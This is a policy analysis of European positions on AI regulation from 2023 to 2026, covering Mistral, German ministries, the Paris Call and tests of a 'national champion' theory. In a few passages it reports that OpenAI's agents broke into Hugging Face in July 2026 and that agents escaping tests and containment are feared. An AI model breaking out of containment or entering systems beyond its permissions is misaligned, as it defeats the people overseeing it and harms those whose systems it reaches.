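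France was still doing some work on AI safety. On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit, the government set up INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It connects four existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria. INESIA studies and tests AI systems but does not regulate them. In 2024, France had also become a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, where Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU.

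### Red lines and the UN, 2025 and 2026

On 22 September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 well-known people and 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself without human permission.

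Two of the organisers had French or European roots: CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and The Future Society, whose estimate of compliance costs played a part in the 2023 debate. Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, signed.

The campaign collected signatures from individuals and organisations, not states. The absence of the French, German and Italian governments from its list is therefore not a refusal and does not indicate their position.

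The UN's own process was more cautious. In August 2025 the General Assembly, including France, Germany and Italy, agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Meetings of the Dialogue were planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use it to compare approaches and discuss cooperation on civilian AI, but it cannot set limits or inspect anyone, so a government with strong objections to regulating models had no reason to oppose it.

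### New Delhi and Évian, 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing power. The final declaration was voluntary and set no limit on AI systems' capabilities. Macron and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spoke there.

France chaired the G7 in 2026. Political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the Évian summit on 17 June. France continued these contacts at a meeting it hosted in November, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

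A week before the Évian meeting, Mensch accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he said OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation of the industry simply to stop others from catching up. Mistral had objected to the rules in 2023, and now it also questioned the motives of the companies asking for regulation.

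### The call for a slower pace

The dispute became much sharper in September 2026. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI was starting to help improve itself and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

The Anthropic CEO's proposal was milder than some headlines suggested. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees would confirm that they had. Companies would also agree on common safety standards, and governments would eventually coordinate.

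Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Nobody knew whether competition law would allow rival companies to agree on a pace.

This was the closest thing to a capability limit that leading developers had publicly supported together. It would limit the speed of improvement without setting a fixed ceiling, and its strictness would depend on how long the evaluators needed.

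### Mistral's answer

Mensch replied on X on Monday 14 September. He told companies to keep designing and building their own AI models and systems, and said they would then face no apocalypse.

Mistral sent a fuller statement to the news agency AFP the next day. Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026) carries AFP's report in Portuguese, and Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) carries it in French. Mistral first acknowledged the danger, writing that AI models become powerful actors when they have some freedom to act and access to tools, that the risk was not only technical, and that careless deployment of AI agents had already led to serious consequences in recent months.

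Mistral then accused "some actors" of using the period to strengthen their market position by promoting regulation designed to favour them over competitors. AFP's report does not quote Mistral naming any company. Mistral added that deploying a model safely takes suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and a strict separation of access rights.

The accusation came on the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. If these three leading companies design the rules, they will probably choose ones they can meet themselves. Several technology investors had also accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to preserve its lead.

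Some observers suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI had postponed its share sale because of concerns about AI safety, which is hard to explain if the warnings were only marketing.

Slowing development of only the most capable models would give Mistral time to catch up, but a limit on everyone, or an expensive system of resident evaluators, could keep the current leaders ahead. Mistral's statement concerned that risk. On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close the gap "very significantly". If he believed this, he had good reason to worry about rules that might take effect just as Mistral reached the frontier.

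In the same interview, he described the American safety debate as "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) adds in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. This is the clearest refusal on record from a European developer, though complying with the appeal was voluntary and Mistral broke no rule.

Mistral blamed the danger on careless deployment and recommended better containment. This resembles the old argument that risk lies in how AI is used. Mensch told CNBC that companies need systems to contain their agents, and that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for them. He therefore had a commercial interest in his argument, as he said his competitors had in theirs.

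The point is sound, since better isolation and stricter access rights would have helped contain OpenAI's agents in July. But no customer had deployed those agents, so a law on customers' uses would not have covered them. Containment also becomes harder as agents get better at finding flaws in the software around them, so the model's capabilities still matter.

### Berlin refuses to slow down

Germany responded on 14 September, before Mistral's statement. A spokesperson for the digital ministry told the news agency dts that the government did not consider slowing AI development a viable path for Europe ("für Europa als nicht gangbaren Weg"), according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026). The government said it aimed to strengthen digital sovereignty, which included advancing AI development in Europe.

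This documented refusal is also the clearest recurrence of Germany's 2023 worry about dependence on American models. Aleph Alpha no longer competed at the frontier. The ministry argued from Europe's general need to develop AI, and its reported remarks do not mention any company.

The ministry also had a practical policy to defend. In March 2026 the cabinet had adopted a plan to at least double Germany's data-centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing, as wallstreet-online's *KI-Alarm* reports.

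The refusal was about Europe; the spokesperson did not say that American companies should keep up their pace. The ministry also said it took the warnings "sehr ernst" (very seriously) and that models which escape from tests and enter other systems on their own would create a completely new kind of threat. On the same day Germany's National Security Council, led by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, discussed the security aspects of AI.

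Karsten Wildberger, the digital affairs minister, went further in an interview described in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*. He called for a global AI authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The authority would need enough technical skill to keep up with the technology. He thought countries should first agree on principles and then on how much to disclose to one another. In his view, only an agreement between the United States and China could solve the problem, because Europe did not control enough of the important steps in making AI.

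Wildberger made points from both sides of the 2023 argument in that interview. He said the issue was ultimately what people do with machines, not the machines themselves. But he warned of agents that break out of a protected environment or start to cooperate on their own, and concluded that people did not yet have the technical means to control them.

He told the broadcaster ntv that it was a mistake to think Europe could "regulate down" the speed of technology and so protect itself, because innovation would move elsewhere and leave Europe more dependent. He still considered state control essential and said that governments must check products and step in when society suffers, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI*. This reasoning helps explain the German position, since it implies that a limit Europe adopts alone only weakens Europe, whereas a worldwide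 one might be acceptable. The argument is consistent, but it lets Germany postpone any limit until the United States and China agree.

Germany had also set up an AI safety institute a few weeks earlier, based on the British one, to analyse models and advise the government. It had started work by mid-September.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. Merz signed it a week after his digital ministry rejected a slowdown. Von der Leyen also signed, which was the most formal response from Brussels to the September debate.

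Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the call's main demands. Companies should adopt safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

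Germany had opposed a binding duty to test models in the 2023 joint paper, but in 2026 its chancellor called for mandatory tests before release. The reference to capability thresholds also revived an idea from the Seoul summit that the Paris summit had dropped.

Merz did not contradict his digital ministry, however. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the signatories did not openly propose a slowdown. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, but the text did not oblige developers to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories did not specify the thresholds or create a mandatory testing system. Governments would have to negotiate both.

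The launch list did not include France, Italy, the United States, China or Britain. The Straits Times counted twenty countries alongside the EU, and Italy is not among the eighteen that Asianet Newsable names or the other two, Finland and Norway.

Neither absence amounts to a refusal, because the statement stayed open to new signatories and both countries belong to the EU, whose Commission president had endorsed it. What Macron said and signed in the following weeks also makes France's absence easier to interpret.

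The UN Security Council, where France has a permanent seat, discussed AI on 23 September. Altman told the meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could keep them safe and under control. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then building systems to evaluate models and verify what states and companies claim. Xinhua reported both statements in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The ban Amodei suggested is a limit on use, which even the three governments that wrote the joint paper could have accepted.

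### Macron asks for an international organisation

Macron called for an international organisation for AI when Pope Leo XIV visited the Élysée Palace in September, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported, citing AFP. He said he did not want the best models to be controlled by a few people who would decide for all humanity, and he did not want progress to lead to a loss of control.

The first aim suits Mistral well, because the company also complains that a few American developers are trying to entrench their power. The second is not tied to any company's interests. By combining them, Macron could support international oversight and still make the French argument for a European competitor.

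His proposal had support from political opponents. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the far-left party La France insoumise, praised it. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, wanted a French public body to test AI systems before they went on sale, as the medicines agency does with drugs. A French government that wanted stricter rules on models would have had allies at home, which weakens any claim that national politics forced it to side with Mistral.

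### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders, researchers and officials, some in Paris and some by video. They produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published that evening. The participants included Altman, Amodei, Mensch and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The full text and an official list of signatories are in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers of frontier models made these commitments:

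- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work towards clear internal governance, with independent oversight and protection for researchers who report problems.

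States and companies together promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. They also agreed to share information on serious incidents and to consider a special mechanism for doing so. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law must settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.

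France's position had changed considerably since 2023. The commitments concern models directly, and some apply before a model has any customers. For example, they include shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use, which address the kind of accident that happened at OpenAI in July and have no counterpart in the joint paper.

The text still contains no capability limit. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. CeSIA, which had helped to organise the red lines campaign, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also notes that there are no shared risk limits. Each developer can therefore still decide how much risk to accept, as under the Seoul commitments two and a half years earlier.

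Mistral signed, six weeks after Mensch had dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for negligence. The wording suited a company that releases open models, because developers have to be able to shut down only models "within their control", which excludes copies others have downloaded. Developers also acknowledged that users can strip the safeguards from a model, but wanted to address this while preserving the benefits of open release. Signing was still significant for Mistral because it put the company on record in favour of independent evaluation.

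The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. Stanciuc leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which makes six countries, and adds Japan's Sakana AI, which makes ten companies. The call was open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times.

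Neither list includes Germany or Italy, although Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and Domyn, an Italian developer of language models, both signed. ABC Color's account of the participants, based on an Élysée statement, includes no German or Italian leader either. Disagreement over substance probably does not explain Germany's absence, since Merz had already signed a text that called for mandatory testing. Italy's position is harder to judge because Italy was missing from both of the autumn's texts.

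France's absence from the Finnish-Norwegian statement now looks less significant, because the Paris Call cites that statement approvingly as part of the groundwork, and the leaders of Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call. France and Germany had each supported independent evaluation of frontier models, but in different documents.

Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This overstates the result, because the United States did not sign even though Bessent took part. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

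### Investment and oversight together

The French and German governments kept asking for faster development. At the German government's digital summit in November, Wildberger said regulation needed to leave "noch mehr Freiraum für Innovation" (even more room for innovation), according to cash.ch's *Deutscher Digitalminister will mehr Tempo bei KI*. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported on 3 December that the French president had urged Europe to keep up with the United States and China.

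Macron supported rules on both uses and models, which the joint paper had treated as alternatives. The day after the Paris Call, Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported that he supported a use-based ban. In an interview with Politico, summarised by the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, he said that Europe was behind and needed more public and private investment. He also called for testing of new models by independent experts before release, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and a system of liability for them.

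Compulsory reporting and liability require laws, and the EU's existing laws would not be enough for liability. In February 2025, during Macron's summit in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive.

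## Does the hope for a champion explain the resistance?

By the end of 2026 the leaders of France and Germany had each endorsed independent testing of frontier models, though both still hoped for a national AI champion. Investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, and the German government was backing Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere. The leaders' endorsements cast some doubt on the usual account that France, Germany and Italy opposed duties on model developers in 2023 to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

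Arda gives the most explicit version of that account. He attributes the final Act's open-source exemption largely to pressure from the three governments. He treats the exemption as evidence that member states work out what burden an EU law will place on them at home and try to reduce it by getting their own demands into the law.

A concession that suits a company is weak evidence of motive, because several other motives could have produced it. A better test is to ask what else should be true if the hope for a champion makes governments resist rules on models:

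- States with a plausible champion should resist more than states without one.
- Resistance should begin around the time the champion appears.
- It should fade if the champion fails.
- It should soften when a rule spares the champion.

Here, a "champion" is a domestic developer of general-purpose models that a government hopes will compete internationally. The test depends on this narrow definition. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) covers regions with about 85% of the world's population and identifies national language models in many of them, including Bulgaria, Greece, Sweden and Singapore. Most of these models serve schools, hospitals or government offices in the local language. If they all counted, nearly every government would have a champion and the theory would be very hard to disprove.

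### The evidence inside the EU

France and Germany were home to the two best-known European start-ups of this kind, and both signed the joint paper. This match is much less striking than it looks, because large states are much more likely than small ones to lead opposition in the Council. If three signatories were picked at random from the five most populous members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), the chance of picking both France and Germany would be 3 in 10. If they were picked from all 27 member states, it would be 25 in 2,925, or less than 1%.

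Italy is the main exception, because it signed even though it had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha in 2023. It may have hoped for a European champion, since the ministers who met in Rome that October welcomed plans for a European consortium to build foundation models. But every member state could have shared that hope, so it does not explain why Italy signed and Spain did not. Italy may instead have worried about its industry in general, or valued a joint initiative with France and Germany.

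Spain, which also had no comparable company, proposed the tiered approach. This seems to be only weak evidence for the theory, because Spain was chairing the Council and drafting for all the governments, as France had been when it proposed duties on general-purpose AI in 2022.

The timing fits the theory better in France than in Germany. In December 2022, before Mistral existed, France joined the other governments in accepting duties on general-purpose AI in principle. Within a year it had a start-up to protect and was leading the opposition. Germany accepted the same text although Aleph Alpha was already building language models. German ministers may have given little thought to a text that put off the details. Still, Germany had a champion for some time before it resisted the rules. ChatGPT changed how governments saw the technology, and it arrived at about the right time to explain both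 countries' behaviour.

### When the champion fails

Aleph Alpha stopped competing at the frontier in September 2024. If Germany had been protecting it, German resistance should have faded afterwards.

Germany softened its opposition to duties on model developers, which took effect on schedule, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a call for mandatory testing before release. Resistance to other limits on AI continued. In November 2025 Germany and France asked for a delay to the rules on high-risk uses, and in September 2026 the German digital ministry rejected a slowdown in European AI development.

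The answer depends on what counts as resistance. Germany behaved roughly as the theory predicts if resistance means opposition to the kind of rule in dispute in 2023. But if it means a preference for lighter AI regulation, Germany still had that preference after the champion was gone, and applied it to the rules that mattered most to German manufacturers.

Two other changes make even the narrower result hard to interpret. Germany had a new government under a different chancellor by 2025. It also had a new prospective champion by the time Merz signed, because Aleph Alpha and Cohere had concluded their merger agreement five days earlier. His digital affairs minister was calling the combined company a global champion.

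### When the rule spares the champion

The last prediction seems to fit France, which accepted the Act in February 2024 with an upper tier that none of Mistral's models had reached. Chun and colleagues report that negotiators set the threshold for that tier at 10^25 FLOP as a compromise between demands for 10^24 and 10^26. The choice among these figures made no immediate difference to Mistral. No European company was on The Future Society's December 2023 list of companies with models at or above 10^24 FLOP.

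An upper tier that spared Mistral had been on offer since October, and France still opposed it in November. The threshold therefore cannot be what persuaded France, unless French officials did not look closely at it until after the joint paper.

The open-source exemption is a better candidate. It saved Mistral real work, and Spain's early November plan had not included it. Arda gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released openly in December 2023. It outperformed the model behind the original ChatGPT, yet stayed below the threshold and was exempt from most of the duties.

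A high threshold may also do little to reassure a government that expects its champion to cross it, as Mistral probably did in July 2024. This allows the theory to fit the French case but makes it harder to test, because the theory would then fit both acceptance and rejection of a high threshold.

### Five countries outside the EU

There are more countries to compare outside the EU, and most of the evidence on their laws comes from Schwab and colleagues. The twenty jurisdictions they cover are not a random sample, and they warn against generalising from them. The absence of a law also does not show resistance, since a parliament may never have considered one.

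South Korea is the hardest case for the theory. Its government funds a programme to develop national foundation models, and large companies such as Samsung have invested in their own. Yet Schwab and colleagues find that it is the only jurisdiction in their sample that has independently imposed binding obligations on providers of general-purpose AI. France and Germany have such obligations only through EU law. South Korea's 2025 framework act and a 2026 decree require AI companies to assess and manage risks.

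The details fit the theory better. The decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. By the outside estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean developer had trained a model with that much compute by July 2026. The heaviest safety duties would therefore fall first on American companies, if Korea can enforce them. The act also mentions none of the catastrophic risks that the EU's Code of Practice covers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It refers instead to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. A government that wanted to regulate models without hindering its own developers might have written much the same law. But Korea might also have chosen the threshold simply because California uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

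In late 2023, **Canada's** start-up Cohere was at least as well established as its French and German counterparts. While France and Germany were trying to remove duties for general-purpose systems from the EU AI Act, the Canadian government proposed adding such duties to its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill it had introduced in June 2022. The bill lapsed without a final vote in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended.

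Later events fit the theory better. The government relied on a voluntary code instead. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law and attributed this to the government's focus on commercialising AI. By late 2026 Ottawa had also put about €1 billion into Cohere. Canada has moved from proposing duties to avoiding them, while its stake in a champion has grown.

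**The United Kingdom** has no frontier champion, since Google owns the London-based DeepMind. According to the theory, it should be freer than France to regulate models, but it has chosen not to. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen relevant British instruments, of which only two are binding, and each of those covers a single sector. The country's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no legal power to make a company change anything. Britain may have held back to attract foreign developers rather than to protect a domestic one.

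India launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with the equivalent of $1.2 billion in government funding. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, the mission developed BharatGen, a language model for sectors including education and farming. India imposes no binding duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues count twenty provisions there, and the only binding one applies to online intermediaries, such as platforms. India has also planned a national database of AI incidents, on the principle that reporting should carry no threat of a penalty.

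**Japan** has a start-up with international ambitions, Sakana AI, and no binding law on general-purpose AI. Its government relies on guidance, which a Japanese expert said companies understand to mean "obey". For example, companies that supply generative AI to the state must pass checks before release and again after a major update.

India and Japan each hope for a domestic developer, and neither binds developers by law, as the theory predicts. But both also put very few binding rules on the use of general-purpose AI, so they seem to prefer guidance to legislation for developers and users alike.

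| Country | Candidate champion | Position on binding duties for model developers | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Opposed them in 2023, accepted them in 2024 | Good on timing, poor on the threshold |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, later Cohere | Opposed them in 2023, backed mandatory testing in 2026 | Partial |
| Italy | None comparable in 2023 | Opposed them in 2023 | Poor |
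| Spain | None comparable | Proposed two tiers as chair of the Council | Good, but the chair had to find a compromise |
| South Korea | State-backed model programme | Enacted them | Poor, unless the high threshold was meant to protect Korean companies |
| Canada | Cohere | Proposed them in 2023, then let the idea drop | Poor at first, better later |
| United Kingdom | None of its own | Enacted none | Poor |
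| India | BharatGen | Enacted none | Good, but India has few binding AI rules of any kind |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Enacted none | Good, with the same reservation |

The other countries in the sample don't show a consistent pattern either. Kenya and Nigeria fit the theory, because they have no company like Mistral and are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers that Schwab and colleagues found. But Brazil's bill contains such duties too, even though Brazil has set aside $200 million for a national language model. None of these bills has passed. South Africa has no champion, but it has no relevant rules either, and its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

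Having a potential national champion is therefore a poor predictor of whether a country imposes binding rules on model developers. It may be a better predictor of what form those rules take, if Korea's high threshold and the EU's open-source exemption both reflect a wish to regulate leading foreign developers first, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### Other explanations of the turn in 2023

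#### Lobbying by American companies

The Dutch research group SOMO attributes the change to American lobbying. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* describes how the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew to Europe to meet senior politicians after ChatGPT appeared, and how the discussion then moved from ethics to competitiveness. It concludes that the lobbying "worked" because France, Germany and Italy turned against strict rules.

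SOMO's account relies on an interview with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, so it is not independent of that organisation's reports. The sequence of events is plausible, but it does not show that the visits changed anyone's position. SOMO is also wrong that self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed in December 2023, because the Act put binding duties on developers.

The companies' own demands are more informative. Google had asked for rules on only the most capable foundation models, whereas the three governments rejected a special tier for those models. The governments' position was closer to that of the German and French industry associations, which also opposed the tiers. Microsoft had earlier asked for rules on applications rather than technology, so American companies may have influenced the governments' general argument, but their influence explains the rejection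 of a special tier less well.

#### The liberals in the German coalition

The Free Democrats, Germany's liberal party, governed with the Social Democrats and the Greens until November 2024. Their digital minister, Volker Wissing, was the most visible German opponent of rules on the technology itself, and a different minister might have been less firm.

But the economy minister, Robert Habeck, was a Green, and he made a similar case in Rome. His ministry had worried about German dependence on American models since at least the spring. Germany also kept asking for lighter AI rules after the liberals had left government. The liberals' presence in government may explain how strongly Germany argued in 2023, but it cannot explain why France and Italy took the same position.

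#### A general worry about competitiveness

This is the best explanation for Italy, and it also explains later events, including the request to delay the high-risk rules. European industry had been making the same argument for years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, claimed that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth.

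The hope for a champion explains well why the three governments opposed the foundation-model rules in particular. The rules on high-risk uses affected far more European companies, and the law professor Philipp Hacker thought they would be the greater obstacle for small firms. A government concerned with the whole economy should have opposed those rules first. Instead, in 2023 the three governments endorsed them and concentrated on rules that mattered directly to a handful of European developers.

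Timing may also explain the resistance. By November, negotiators had already settled most of the duties for high-risk systems, but the rules for foundation models were still open. Governments may have fought over the chapter they could still change.

#### Attachment to open source

President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers, and Chun and colleagues also name LAION, a German non-profit that supports open models, among the groups that tried to influence the Act. The timing is consistent with a concern for open source, since Spain proposed to abolish open-source exemptions on 7 November and the revolt in the Council's working party came two days later.

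An exemption for open models would have met this concern, but the three governments wanted no binding duties on any foundation model, open or closed. The concern probably shaped the concession France eventually received more than it shaped the joint paper. It is also hard to separate from the champion theory, since Mistral was the open-source developer Macron most wanted to help.

#### A sincere view that uses are the right target

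The three governments may have believed what they wrote. Slovenia had drafted the Council's first compromise on the same principle in 2021, before there was a foundation-model industry to protect, and German ministers were still making the argument in 2026. The principle is also reasonable for many harms.

The three governments' conduct is less consistent with the principle of regulating uses of AI. All three accepted duties on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and their joint paper proposed compulsory model cards. In 2025, France and Germany asked to postpone the use-based rules that the principle favours. This suggests that the principle mattered less to the governments than the burden on companies, though it does not prove they were insincere.

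#### What evidence would tell them apart

These motives could all have operated at once. A minister who fears for competitiveness is more likely to listen to a start-up, and a start-up gives a general worry a name and a face. The useful question is which of them the governments could have done without, and some documents could help to answer it:

- Italian ministry papers from October and November 2023 would be the most valuable. If officials discussed an Italian developer or the planned European consortium, the champion theory would gain its missing case. If they wrote only about administrative burdens, it would lose one of its three countries.
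- Successive drafts of the joint paper would show who wrote each demand and when. Passages that matched Aleph Alpha's lobby papers would point in one direction, and passages that matched American companies' proposals would point in another.
- A record of the offers Spain made could separate support for open source from broader opposition. If France turned down an exemption that covered Mistral's models, neither open source nor the protection of Mistral as it then stood would be a sufficient explanation.
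- Correspondence between the German ministries would show whether the economy ministry or the liberals' digital ministry moved first.
- The positions of the other 24 governments on 9 November would show whether states without a champion were also objecting, as Taylor Wessing's wording suggests.

On the present evidence, the hope for a champion best explains why France and Germany targeted foundation models. General worry about competitiveness best explains why Italy joined them and why pressure for lighter rules continued.

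### Duties on developers are not capability limits

The three governments were resisting requirements for documents, tests and audits, none of which would have capped a model's abilities. So even if the hope for a champion fit their resistance perfectly, that would not establish the lesson people often draw from 2023 about limits on AI capabilities.

A direct test would compare how countries with and without champions treat capability limits, but there is little to compare. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 24 concern a capability, and only about a fifth of those are in binding law. None specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

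The United Arab Emirates wrote ten of the 24, more than any other country in the sample. Its ethics guidelines say, for instance, that AI systems should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The UAE also has a state-backed developer with international ambitions, which released the Falcon models. This suggests that hoping for a champion does not make governments hostile to capability limits as such. But the guidelines are not binding at the federal level, so they don't restrict the developer. India's guidelines, which ask for human approval before an AI takes critical actions on its own, are similar.

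Capability limits also differ from the 2023 rules in who has to act. Schwab and colleagues point out that a regulator can test a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. A capability limit therefore puts the burden on a developer such as Mistral just as it is trying to bring a product to market. That is a reason to expect champions to dislike such limits even more than paperwork, unless the limits are well above what their own models can do.

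### Could a country that is behind gain from a limit?

A country without a leading developer has an obvious reason to want the leaders to slow down. In an unrestrained race, it may fall further behind, lose workers and tax revenue to foreign companies, and depend on them for essential services. It also shares the risk of an accident it cannot prevent. It would give up little under a worldwide limit, because its own companies could not have gone beyond it anyway.

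A simple calculation shows where a champion comes in. Suppose a government believes that its champion has a probability *p* of reaching the frontier, that this would be worth *G* to the country, and that the country would lose *L* if foreign companies pulled further ahead instead. Set the value of a limit that keeps everyone roughly where they are at zero. The race is then worth

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

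The government should prefer the race only if *p*, its champion's chance of winning, is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from winning and *L* is the loss from not winning. With invented values of 100 for *G* and 10 for *L*, the break-even probability is about 9%. A government that gives its champion a 5% chance would expect to lose 4.5 from the race and should support the limit. One that gives it a 20% chance would expect to gain 12 and should oppose the limit. Adding the risk of a catastrophe makes the race less attractive to everyone.

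This is probably the strongest form of the champion theory. A champion can change a government's position without being strong or even lobbying, as long as the government believes in it. When Arthur Mensch of Mistral said in September 2026 that his next models would close much of the gap with the Americans, he was in effect arguing for a high value of *p*.

The same reasoning might apply to the leaders themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing superintelligence development would go against a state's interest. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Critics replied that rivals would carry on developing it. The American Enterprise Institute pointed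 to the head of Alibaba, who soon afterwards announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

#### Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Some advocates of limits want middle powers to act without waiting for the United States and China. Under the most detailed proposal, an agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would accept inspections and common limits on dangerous AI research. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.

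If an outsider crossed agreed lines, all members would together tighten export controls, then impose sanctions, and eventually isolate it economically. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as grounds for self-defence. The advocates expect each new member to make it harder to stay outside, until a superpower would rather join than be isolated. They argue that the coalition must form early, because a state that believes it is close to superintelligence might accept almost any economic loss to get there.

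Europe would bring real leverage to such a coalition through ASML's chip-making machines. But the United States could pressure members one at a time, offering each a separate deal or threatening it with tariffs. To prevent this, advocates propose heavy penalties for members that leave, though they concede that governments would first have to be deeply convinced of the danger. France, Germany and Italy clearly lacked that conviction in 2023, when they opposed compulsory testing less than three weeks after signing a warning of catastrophic risk at Bletchley.

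Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier AI development. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks these states should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence. It thinks that middle powers should help the United States to beat China, rather than form a coalition against the leaders, and should use America's need for their help as bargaining power. A government that accepts Forethought's advice has no reason to support a limit on American developers, whether or not it has a champion.

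A treaty led by the two superpowers would avoid having to coerce them. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make the United States and China the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development might join the council later. Middle powers would get the benefit of the limit with less of the risk, but they would have less say over its terms.

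In 2023 the EU already had a more modest source of leverage in access to its market. How much leverage this gives depends on the kind of rule. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation to European customers and much less to everyone else. In that case, a documentation rule changes little outside Europe. A rule that requires changes to the model itself may have more effect elsewhere, because making a separate version for each market is expensive and the European version may become the global one.

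The upper tier that France, Germany and Italy opposed contained the duties most likely to have that effect. It would also have applied first to their champions' American competitors.
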